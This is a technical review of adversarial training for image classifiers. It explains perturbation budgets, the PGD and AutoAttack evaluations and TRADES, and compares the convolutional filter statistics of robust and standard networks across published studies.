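# Adversarial training, filter weights and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

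## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and convolutional filters

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change people hardly notice can make a network return the wrong label, if the change is computed to raise the network's error. A change computed for one network could also fool another trained on different pictures, so these failures are not accidents of a single training run.

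Adversarial training includes such altered pictures in the training data. Networks trained this way resist many attacks, but they usually misclassify ordinary pictures more often than networks of the same design trained without it. Their convolutional filters, the small arrays of weights that perform most of the computation in these classifiers, also differ measurably. Researchers disagree about how the loss of accuracy is related to the changes in the filters.

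### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a picture x that the network correctly classifies as class c. It is an altered picture z that meets three conditions: the network assigns z to a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid picture, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), x is a photograph of a panda, and z looks like the same photograph to a human, but the network classifies it as another animal.

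The distance ε is the perturbation budget. Most work measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 10,000 pictures reserved for testing. An 8-bit image records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each).

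*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) helps show why such small changes are enough. Suppose one unit of a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, the total grows by about 96 times the average weight size, though no single input changes by more than eight levels.

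The budget must also be small so that the right answer does not change. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust networks and adopted budgets from earlier work at which the true label should stay the same. They acknowledge that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Rotations and colour shifts, which fall outside this budget, can also fool a classifier.

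### PGD, AutoAttack and the two accuracies

An attack needs a direction in which to change the pixels. The loss, L, supplies it. This is the number that training tries to lower, and it is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Its derivative with respect to the pixel values, the input gradient, tells an attacker which way to nudge each value so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once, moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

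1. Start from the original picture plus a random perturbation that fits the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Raise each value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Where a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

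Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two grey levels each for their CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of eight levels. Seven steps could change a pixel value by up to fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may use the whole budget on each picture. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because a better attack may succeed on a picture where another failed. Every measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true robust accuracy is NP-hard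 even for networks with a single layer, which in practice makes it infeasible for large ones.

PGD can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this to two causes. A fixed step size works badly on some networks, and the usual loss flattens out when a network is extremely confident, until the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and the other with a loss that stays the same when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradient. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

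Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic outputs and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one CIFAR-10 network fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. A public network by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is some reason to trust adversarial training over the defences whose accuracy fell sharply. AutoAttack remains the common standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it alongside PGD at a budget of 8/255. However, PGD and AutoAttack give different measurements of robust accuracy, so their results aren't directly comparable.

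### Training against the attack

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unmodified pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the worst loss that the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is a training picture, y its label and δ the perturbation. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses the weights to minimize that maximum. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates the solution with PGD. For each small batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the originals with the perturbed pictures, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The weights have then changed, so it runs a new attack on the next batch. These repeated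 attacks slow training, typically by more than tenfold according to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

The same paper introduced TRADES, a variant that separates the two aims:

minimise the average of ( L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) )

In this formula, f(x) is the network's output for the picture x, and x′ ranges over all pictures within the budget around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures, without using the true label, how far the output can move when the picture changes within the budget. A network that gave the same output for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless, and the first term is there to prevent that. The factor 1/λ sets the weight given to stability.

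Zhang and colleagues tested ten values of 1/λ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). At 1/λ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy, measured under twenty steps of PGD, was 26.53%. At 1/λ = 5, they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Each increase in 1/λ raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but the ratio of gain to loss varied widely. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 added eleven points of robust accuracy and lost less than two points of clean accuracy, while going from 3 to 5 added one point and lost two. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%, so the size of the trade-off depends on the task.

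Published networks show the same pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, report an average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.9% for robust networks and 92.2% for networks they trained on the same architectures without any defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found a wider gap in a newer and larger comparison, which covered 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their clean accuracy averaged 87.49%, which was 7.59 points below that of standard networks with the same or a related architecture, and their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. For the 41 exact architecture matches, the gap in clean accuracy was 7.92 points. The standard networks come from published papers and code collections with different training recipes, so the second decimal means little. About a quarter of the robust networks also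 used extra training data, which tends to raise both accuracies, so the gap might well be larger with equal data.

### Convolution layers, slices and filters

The weights in question sit in convolution layers. Such a layer takes in a stack of equally large images, its input channels, and puts out another stack, its output channels. In the first layer the input channels are the red, green and blue parts of the picture. In later layers they are the outputs of earlier ones. To compute one value of one output channel, the layer takes a small window, usually 3 by 3, at the same place in every input channel, multiplies each value in the windows by a weight, and adds up the products. Then the window moves along and the layer does the same again with the same weights:

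output(o, i, j) = sum over c, u, v of W(o, c, u, v) × input(c, i + u, j + v)

Here o is the output channel, c is the input channel, i and j give the position in the image, and u and v give the position in the window. The weights W form a four-dimensional block, or tensor, of size output channels × input channels × k × k, where k is the width of the window. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and k = 3 has 36,864 weights.

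This block divides naturally into slices or filters. A slice is the 3-by-3 array of nine weights left when both o and c are fixed, and it links one input channel to one output channel. A filter is the full set of slices left when only o is fixed, which together produce one output channel. In the example, each filter holds 64 slices and 576 weights, and the whole layer has 64 filters and 4,096 slices.

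The two main papers on the subject use the word "filter" for different things. Gavrikov and Keuper use it for a slice, and call the larger object a "filterbank". Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, use it for all the weights that feed one output channel. The 615,863,744 "filters" that Gavrikov and Keuper collected are therefore slices, whereas each filter mean that Wei and colleagues plot is an average over all of an output channel's weights. An average over 576 weights varies much less than an average over nine. If the 64 slices of a filter varied independently, the filter means would have one eighth of the slice means' spread. A sharp distribution of filter means in one paper can therefore be consistent with a broad distribution of slices in another.

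Many of these networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each channel, it subtracts the mean of the values over the current batch of pictures and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so that the network can recover whatever scale and offset the next layer needs. After training, stored averages replace the batch's mean and standard deviation, and the step becomes a fixed rescaling and shift of each channel.

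### Architecture and trained network

A network's architecture specifies its layers and operations, including the number of layers, the number of channels in each, and their order. It does not specify the weights. Each choice of weights gives one function from pictures to labels, so an architecture defines a set of functions, and training selects one of them. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten settings of 1/λ all belong to the set defined by ResNet-18.

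In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished between the functions a network can represent and the one that training finds. A network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as desired, including functions that resist adversarial perturbations. But training won't necessarily find such a function, and nothing in the standard training objective favours one. In the same paper, they also observed that their network's weights had changed significantly and become more localised after adversarial training on MNIST.

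Mądry and colleagues made a related point about the min-max problem. For a given task and budget, the lowest achievable loss depends only on the architecture, while the loss that a particular training run reaches also depends on other factors, such as the training method and the data. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weight statistics describe a single trained network, so they can't establish a limit of the architecture. Establishing a limit requires showing that no setting of the weights can exceed it, including settings that no known training method finds.

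Wei and colleagues argue for such a limit because standard and adversarial training leave differently distributed weights in the same architecture. They infer that a static network, which applies the same filters to every picture, can hardly contain both kinds of weights. However, a difference between trained networks does not settle whether one architecture can be both accurate and robust.

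## Diversity, sparsity and orthogonality of filters in standard and robust networks

In June 2022, Gavrikov and Keuper published the largest comparison of weights with and without adversarial training. They compared the roughly 616 million slices in 71 robust networks of 13 architectures from the RobustBench leaderboard with the slices in standard networks of the same architectures. In the robust networks, the slices had more varied patterns, fewer were close to zero, and the filters overlapped less. These differences were large on CIFAR-10 and much smaller on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

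### The networks in the comparison

Various research groups had trained the robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes, so each class has fewer examples. For each architecture among the robust networks, Gavrikov and Keuper trained one network without any defence or extra data. Their own training gave poor results on ImageNet, so there they used ready-made networks from timm, a public library of image models.

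Each robust network has a standard counterpart with the same architecture, but the two differ in more than adversarial training. Some robust networks were trained on extra images, and Gavrikov and Keuper did not control the training recipes for the timm networks.

Gavrikov and Keuper's earlier paper, *CNN Filter DB* (2022), gathered 1.46 billion filter slices from 647 public networks for 11 kinds of task. The robust ImageNet classifiers in that collection had almost no near-zero slices in their deeper layers, and their slices were more varied at every depth than those of the regular ImageNet classifiers. But this comparison was even less controlled than their later one. The regular classifiers were a mixed collection, so some of the difference could have come from architecture.

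### How the weight statistics work

All these statistics come from the weights alone, without running the network on any picture. Principal component analysis looks for the patterns that account for most of the variation among slices. Gavrikov and Keuper first discard the slices that are almost zero. They write each remaining slice as a row of nine numbers and divide the row by its largest absolute entry, so that only the pattern matters and not its strength. Then they subtract the average row. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, yields nine perpendicular patterns, the principal components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. If σ_i is the singular value of component i, its share of the variance is

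share_i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_9²)

For example, slices could have two weights instead of nine. After scaling, the slices (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−3, −3) become (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They lie on one line, so one component accounts for 100% of the variance. The slices (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) vary equally in two directions, so each component accounts for 50%.

Sparsity is the share of a layer's slices that are close to zero throughout:

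sparsity = (slices whose largest absolute entry is at most M/100) / (all slices in the layer)

Here M is the largest absolute weight in the layer. If M is 0.5, a slice counts as sparse when none of its nine weights exceeds 0.005 in absolute value. If 1,024 of 4,096 slices are sparse, the layer's sparsity is 0.25. A slice with one large weight and eight zeros does not count as sparse. This measure is different from the sparsity of the input gradient, which rises with adversarial training according to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026).

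Batch normalisation makes sparsity harder to interpret. It rescales every channel, so shrinking a whole filter a hundredfold hardly changes what the network computes but can make every slice of that filter count as sparse.

Variance entropy measures how evenly the variance is distributed over the nine components. Gavrikov and Keuper calculate it for one layer at a time, again without the near-zero slices but this time without rescaling the others:

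H = − sum over i of share_i × log10(share_i)

H is 0 when one component has all the variance, 0.301 when two components have half each, and log10(9) = 0.954, the maximum, when nine components have equal shares. The random slices of an untrained network also come close to the maximum, so a high value isn't always a good sign.

Orthogonality concerns whole filters, because comparing individual slices would have taken too much computation. Scale each of a layer's n filters to length one and write them as the rows of a matrix W. Then

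orthogonality = 1 − ‖W Wᵀ − I‖₁ / (n × (n − 1))

The matrix W Wᵀ contains the cosine of the angle between each pair of filters. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each filter's comparison with itself, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values that remain. The score is one minus the average absolute cosine. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. The filters (1, 0) and (2, 0), whose outputs differ only in scale, score 0. The filters (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.4.

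To compare two groups of networks, Gavrikov and Keuper compute one set of components from all the slices together. Each slice then has nine coefficients, one for the amount of each component in it. For component i, the histograms of these coefficients in the two groups are P_i and Q_i, and the divergence between the groups is

D = sum over i of share_i × sum over bins x of [ P_i(x) log(P_i(x)/Q_i(x)) + Q_i(x) log(Q_i(x)/P_i(x)) ]

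This is a weighted and symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero for identical histograms and has no upper limit. For example, suppose there are two bins, and the coefficients split 50 to 50 in one group and 80 to 20 in the other. With natural logarithms, the inner sum is 0.42, and a component that explains 67% of the variance would add 0.28 to D.

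The earlier database helps show how large a given value of D is. Gavrikov and Keuper had trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The divergence between runs stayed below 0.0006 for ResNet-9, a small network, and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. They kept the near-zero slices, so these values are only roughly comparable with later ones.

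### More varied slices, especially in deep layers

The principal components are nearly the same in robust and standard networks, but each one's share of the variance differs. In standard networks, the first three components account for 67%, 12% and 8% of the variance, compared with 39%, 21% and 14% in robust networks. The entropy calculated from all nine shares is about 0.52 for the standard networks and 0.75 for the robust ones.

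The difference depends strongly on depth. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten equal sections from input to output and computed the divergence for each. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the divergence was low through most of the network and peaked in the last fifth. On ImageNet, it peaked in the eighth section and was minimal after that.

They also compared slices from the last convolution layer of two WideResNet-34-10 networks (34 layers, with many channels per layer), one adversarially trained and one standard. Most of the standard network's slices looked like a Gaussian blur, which averages each value with its neighbours. The robust network's slices had richer patterns, and the same contrast appeared in several other deep layers.

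The layer statistics are consistent with the drawings. Sparsity varied greatly between layers in standard networks. It was lower and varied less in robust networks, with exceptions in the first layers and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest ones. Variance entropy fell towards the end of both kinds of network, but the fall began later and was smaller in robust ones. Orthogonality rose with depth in robust networks until the last tenth of the network, but eventually declined in standard ones.

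Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that spare capacity largely explains this. A large network can classify the CIFAR-10 training pictures without using all its slices, and the unused ones end up near zero or as copies of one another. Resisting an attacker is harder and takes up more of the network. Their earlier database supports this explanation, because harder tasks had a similar effect without any attacker. Networks with the same architecture and training settings had more near-zero slices on CIFAR-10 than on the harder CIFAR-100, and some deep layers had an entropy close to zero. If the explanation is right, much of the difference between standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10 comes from unused capacity in the standard network and is weak evidence about which patterns robustness requires.

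### Thresholding filters in the first layer

Standard and robust networks differ most in the first layer, where the difference is also easiest to see. A standard first layer has a wide assortment of filters, typically edge detectors and colour blobs. In almost all the robust CIFAR networks, many first-layer filters have weight only at the centre of each slice, so their output at a given position depends only on the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. This change is confined to the first layer. When Gavrikov and Keuper pooled the first layer's slices with those of the second, the shift disappeared.

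Such filters may remove small perturbations. In most of these networks, a ReLU follows the convolution, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a picture with one channel, a centre-only filter followed by a ReLU computes

output = max(0, αx − β)

where x is the pixel value, α the centre weight and β an offset. With α = 1, as Mądry and colleagues point out, every pixel below β − ε gives zero, whatever an attacker does within the budget. On MNIST they used a budget of 0.3. If β is 0.5, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, and the output remains zero. Brighter pixels have no such protection: lowering one from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the output from 0.4 to 0.1. The method suits handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, better than photographs with many intermediate values.

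Mądry and colleagues had found that, after adversarial training, one of their MNIST networks used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer thus produced three copies of the input image with different thresholds. By the definition above, its sparsity would be 29/32, or 0.91, so robust networks do not have fewer near-zero slices in every layer.

The evidence that these filters block perturbations on CIFAR-10 is visual. Gavrikov and Keuper ran a picture of a cat through a robust WideResNet-34-10 with and without an adversarial perturbation, then subtracted one set of first-layer outputs from the other. The perturbation had disappeared from the cat in some channels and from the background or foreground in others. They chose the filters at random but showed only one network, and they presented the role of the ReLU as a hypothesis.

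Centre-only filters also appear without adversarial training, so they are not proof of it. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes ResNet-110 networks that were trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with 90% of the pixels missing and also had first-layer weights concentrated at the centre. The proposed reason is that neighbouring pixels were no longer reliably related, so the network passed on scaled copies of the picture. When the share of missing pixels varied at random, the first layer contained both concentrated and ordinary filters.

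Such filters are also not enough to make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues tried to reproduce the features of their robust MNIST networks by hand, without adversarial training. These features included the thresholding filters, concentrated weights in the second layer and unequal offsets for the ten digit classes. PGD attacks succeeded against the resulting networks on every test picture.

Gavrikov and Keuper left out the first layers of ImageNet networks because these usually have filters larger than 3 by 3, but they expected a similar change there. In *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) later displayed the 7-by-7 first-layer filters of two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks. The standard network had clear edge and colour filters, while the adversarially trained one largely lacked such detail. This fits Gavrikov and Keuper's expectation,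 but it is a picture of one pair of networks, with no measurements.

### Weight differences and accuracy gaps on three datasets

Across the three datasets, larger changes in slice patterns go with smaller losses of clean accuracy, the opposite of what one might expect if the changes caused the losses. The accuracies, divergences and network sizes below come from Gavrikov and Keuper, and the gap is the difference between their two average clean accuracies.

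| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Gap in points | Divergence D | Average slices per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 5.3 | 0.55 | 9.1 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 10.5 | 0.16 | 9.3 million |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 60.7% | 17.8 | 0.01 | 2.0 million |

The CIFAR-10 divergence is about twenty times the largest divergence caused by changing the random seed in MobileNetV2, and about a thousand times the largest in ResNet-9. The ImageNet divergence is smaller than the MobileNetV2 maximum. By this measure, robust and standard ImageNet networks have almost the same distribution of slice patterns, although their clean accuracies are furthest apart.

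Gavrikov and Keuper warn against concluding that robust and standard ImageNet networks are inherently alike. The ImageNet networks had less than a quarter as many 3-by-3 slices, so they probably had less idle capacity for adversarial training to fill. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR, and even so their robust accuracy averaged only 30.8%. A network that is only moderately robust may have changed less. The sample also included fewer ImageNet networks.

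These cautions do not explain the contrast between the two CIFAR datasets, for which the budget and the number of training images were the same and the networks were about equally large. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the divergence fell by more than two thirds while the accuracy gap doubled. Robust accuracy also fell, from 56.7% to 29.0%, so the CIFAR-100 networks may have changed less because they became less robust. Two datasets are not conclusive, but they make it harder to treat the difference in weights as a measure of the accuracy lost, which is relevant to Wei and colleagues' argument.

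A large accuracy gap can accompany a small divergence partly because D compares how often each pattern occurs and ignores where in the network it occurs. Shuffling the slices within every layer would leave the sparsity, variance entropy and D unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop working. Two networks can therefore compute very different functions with nearly the same collection of slices.

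### Whether varied filters make a network robust

Standard ImageNet networks have few near-zero slices, high variance entropy and high orthogonality, yet they are not robust. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that these qualities are not enough for robustness. They suspect that the qualities are necessary, but comparing trained networks can't show that.

An experiment that changes the slices directly gives better evidence. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) kept the 3-by-3 slices at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network, including 1-by-1 convolutions, which add up channels in adjustable proportions. A 1-by-1 convolution directly after a layer of random slices is equivalent to a single convolution whose slices are weighted sums of the random ones. With enough random slices, training can produce nearly any pattern this way, but it is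 less likely to make the combined slices all alike.

The base network was a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with four runs for each setting. The frozen network with 128 times the usual number of random slices in each layer averaged 91.89% clean accuracy, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary network. It was also more robust to a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255. With 16 or 32 times the usual number, it was slightly less robust than the ordinary network, even though its combined slices were more varied. Gavrikov and Keuper infer that diversity only partly explains robustness. They also say that the gains were much smaller than those from adversarial training and would probably not hold against attacks with a larger budget.

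*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports a similar result for ResNets that mix neighbouring pixels and channels in separate steps. Networks with random, frozen spatial filters were significantly more robust than fully trained ones, without any change to the training procedure. So a network can gain some robustness without learning special spatial patterns, and standard training can produce patterns that make it less robust.

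### Later studies and vision transformers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison at a similar scale. The closest recent work uses small networks or examines something other than slices. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, trained four-layer networks without convolutions on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. In their architecture, an entirely linear part of the network switches the units of another part on or off. Because this part is linear, its layers combine into one set of weights per switch, which can be compared directly with the picture data.

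The combined weights of the standard networks aligned more closely with the main directions of variation in the training images than those of the adversarially trained networks. In the robust networks, the training images also tended to lie further from the points at which switches flip, so a perturbation flipped fewer switches. The two kinds of training again produced measurably different weights, but these results concern how the weights relate to the data, so they neither confirm nor contradict the findings on slice diversity.

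Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, have no direct counterpart to most of these slices. They cut a picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and combine the patches using a mechanism called attention. The filters that convert the patches are the closest equivalent to a first convolution layer. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) shows the principal components of these filters for ViT-B16, a standard transformer, after training with different mixtures of clean and adversarial pictures. The patterns were mostly black and white at one extreme and mostly coloured at the other, but a misprint in the caption assigns both descriptions to the same setting, so the caption doesn't establish which patterns come from adversarial training. Intermediate mixtures produced circles and stars that appeared at neither extreme,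 so training on both kinds of picture did more than blend the two sets of filters.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) examines internal signals and attention rather than filters. It compares networks before and after further training on altered pictures, such as blurred ones. The retrained networks tended to reach the right answer in an earlier layer, but this improvement did not carry over to other types of alteration. Blur is also a common distortion rather than a perturbation computed to fool the network.

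Gavrikov and Keuper ended their 2022 study by asking whether rewarding better filters during training could raise robustness. *S2O* (2026) comes close to testing this. It combines adversarial training with control of the weights' second-order statistics, which describe how weights vary individually and together. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.2 points for the transformer ViT-B and by 3.4 points for DeiT-S, and clean accuracy also rose. Shaping the weights can therefore help a network that already receives adversarial training. *S2O* does not test whether more diverse or more orthogonal slices would help on their own, because its method controls different statistics and still relies on adversarial training.

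## Filter means, norms, rank and smoothness

Wei and colleagues measure the average of all the weights in a filter, which is a coarser statistic than the diversity of slices. These averages vary less in the robust networks they examined than in the standard ones. Other papers report how adversarial training changes the size, rank, sparsity and smoothness of weights. Several of their results seem to conflict, but differences in definition, layer, dataset and weight scale can explain most of the conflicts.

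### Histograms of filter means

For a layer with C input channels and k-by-k slices, the mean of filter o is

mean(o) = ( sum over c, u, v of W(o, c, u, v) ) / (C × k × k)

If every input channel has the same constant value a, the filter's output is C × k × k × mean(o) × a. The mean therefore measures the response to a featureless input and doesn't capture the filter's pattern. For example, the filters (1, −1) and (100, −100) both have a mean of zero.

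In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues plotted the filter means in the second convolution layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They compared one standard network with three robust ones, each trained with a different method. One method gives special treatment to pictures that the network misclassifies. The other two use distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of stronger "teacher" networks. The three robust histograms resembled one another, and all were much narrower than the standard one. Wei and colleagues then plotted the first two convolution layers of MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-34-8, also on CIFAR-10. The only robust method in these plots was MTARD, which has one teacher for clean pictures and another for adversarial ones. In all three architectures, the robust histograms were again much narrower than the standard ones.

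The second layer of a ResNet-18 usually has 64 filters, so each histogram summarises only 64 numbers. If these were independent draws from a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have a standard error of about 9%, so the small number of filters would not explain a large gap. The gap could still vary between training runs, and Wei and colleagues show no repeated runs with different seeds. They also report no variance or test statistic, and show no layer beyond the second. On CIFAR-10, Gavrikov and Keuper found large differences in slice patterns in the last fifth of the network, which these histograms do not cover. Wei and colleagues' theory for the gap concerns PGD training and TRADES, but the robust networks in the histograms were trained with neither method.

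The widths are comparable only within an architecture. In the standard layout of ResNet-50, the second convolution has 1-by-1 slices, so each mean averages 64 weights instead of the 576 in ResNet-18. If the weights were independent and had equal spread, the ResNet-50 means would vary three times as much for that reason alone.

### The same function with a narrower histogram

A histogram of filter means can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose that the filter means in one layer have a standard deviation of 0.02 and that batch normalisation follows the layer. Now multiply every weight in the layer by 0.25. The standard deviation of the means falls to 0.005, and every output z of the convolution becomes 0.25z. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel shrink by the same factor, so batch normalisation gives

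(0.25z − 0.25μ) / (0.25σ) = (z − μ) / σ

This is the value it gave before. The calculation ignores a small constant that programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and in a finished network the stored averages need the same rescaling. The network returns the same output for every picture, clean or perturbed, so its clean and robust accuracy stay the same even though its histogram now looks more like a robust network's. Multiplying the weights by 4 would have the opposite effect on the histogram.

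A small correction would remove this ambiguity. For a filter with n weights, the ratio

√n × mean / (square root of the sum of the squared weights)

always lies between −1 and 1, and rescaling the filter leaves it unchanged. It is the cosine of the angle between the filter and one whose weights are all equal. A histogram of these ratios would show whether adversarial training changes the balance of positive and negative weights or only their scale. Wei and colleagues plot the raw means, which can't separate the two.

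The scale of the weights also depends on ordinary training settings. Most training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) summarise earlier work on this in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, explaining that batch normalisation cancels the direct effect of the shrinking, but that each later training step then changes the weights more relative to their size. In the example above, making the weights four times smaller makes their gradient four times as large, so a step with the same learning rate has sixteen times the relative effect on the weights.

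Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether small weights are better. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on the distance between the sum of squared weights and a target set slightly above the value that weight decay had produced. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 94.86% clean accuracy with this penalty, 94.06% with weight decay and 93.46% with neither. A network with larger weights can thus be at least as accurate as one with smaller weights, so weight size alone is a poor guide to how a network behaves.

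### Frobenius and spectral norms

Two norms are common measures of the size of a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input vector. The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it reflects how the matrix scales inputs in all directions, not only the most sensitive one.

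Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpolated Adversarial Training* that adversarial training increased the Frobenius norm in every layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the spectral norm in most layers. The network had six fully connected layers with 512 hidden units and no convolutions. The increases were smaller or absent when the training also included blends of pairs of pictures, the method the paper proposes.

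Larger norms can be consistent with the narrow histograms of Wei and colleagues, because a filter's norm can grow while its mean shrinks. The squared norm of a filter with n weights is n × (mean² + variance of the weights). For example, the filter (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mean of 0.1 and a norm of 0.2, while (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) has a mean of 0 and a norm of 0.6. The two papers also used different datasets and kinds of layer, which is another reason both results can be correct.

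Lamb and colleagues use linear regression to explain the larger norms. The loss is ½‖Xw − Y‖², where each row of X is a training picture, and its gradient with respect to w is Xᵀ(Xw − Y). Every training step therefore adds a weighted sum of training pictures to w. If w starts at zero, it never gains a component at right angles to all the pictures, and training finds the solution with the smallest norm. Adversarial perturbations point in other directions, so training on perturbed pictures can add such components and make w longer.

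Real networks start from random weights, which already have components at right angles to the data. Adversarial training can shrink these components instead of adding to them, so we can't tell from the regression argument whether the norm will rise or fall. Larger norms in all layers also don't necessarily change the labels a network assigns. In a ReLU network without offsets, doubling every weight multiplies all the final outputs by the same positive number, so the network becomes more confident but each picture keeps its label.

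### Low rank and sparsity

Adversarial training produced weights of lower rank and greater sparsity in the small networks of Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, but in a trained network hardly any singular value is exactly zero. Langenberg and colleagues therefore used two ratios:

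effective rank = (sum of the singular values) / (Frobenius norm)

effective sparsity = (sum of the absolute weights) / (Frobenius norm)

A matrix with four equal non-zero singular values has an effective rank of 2, and a matrix with only one non-zero singular value has an effective rank of 1. Effective sparsity applies the same calculation to individual weights, so a lower value means a sparser matrix, despite the name.

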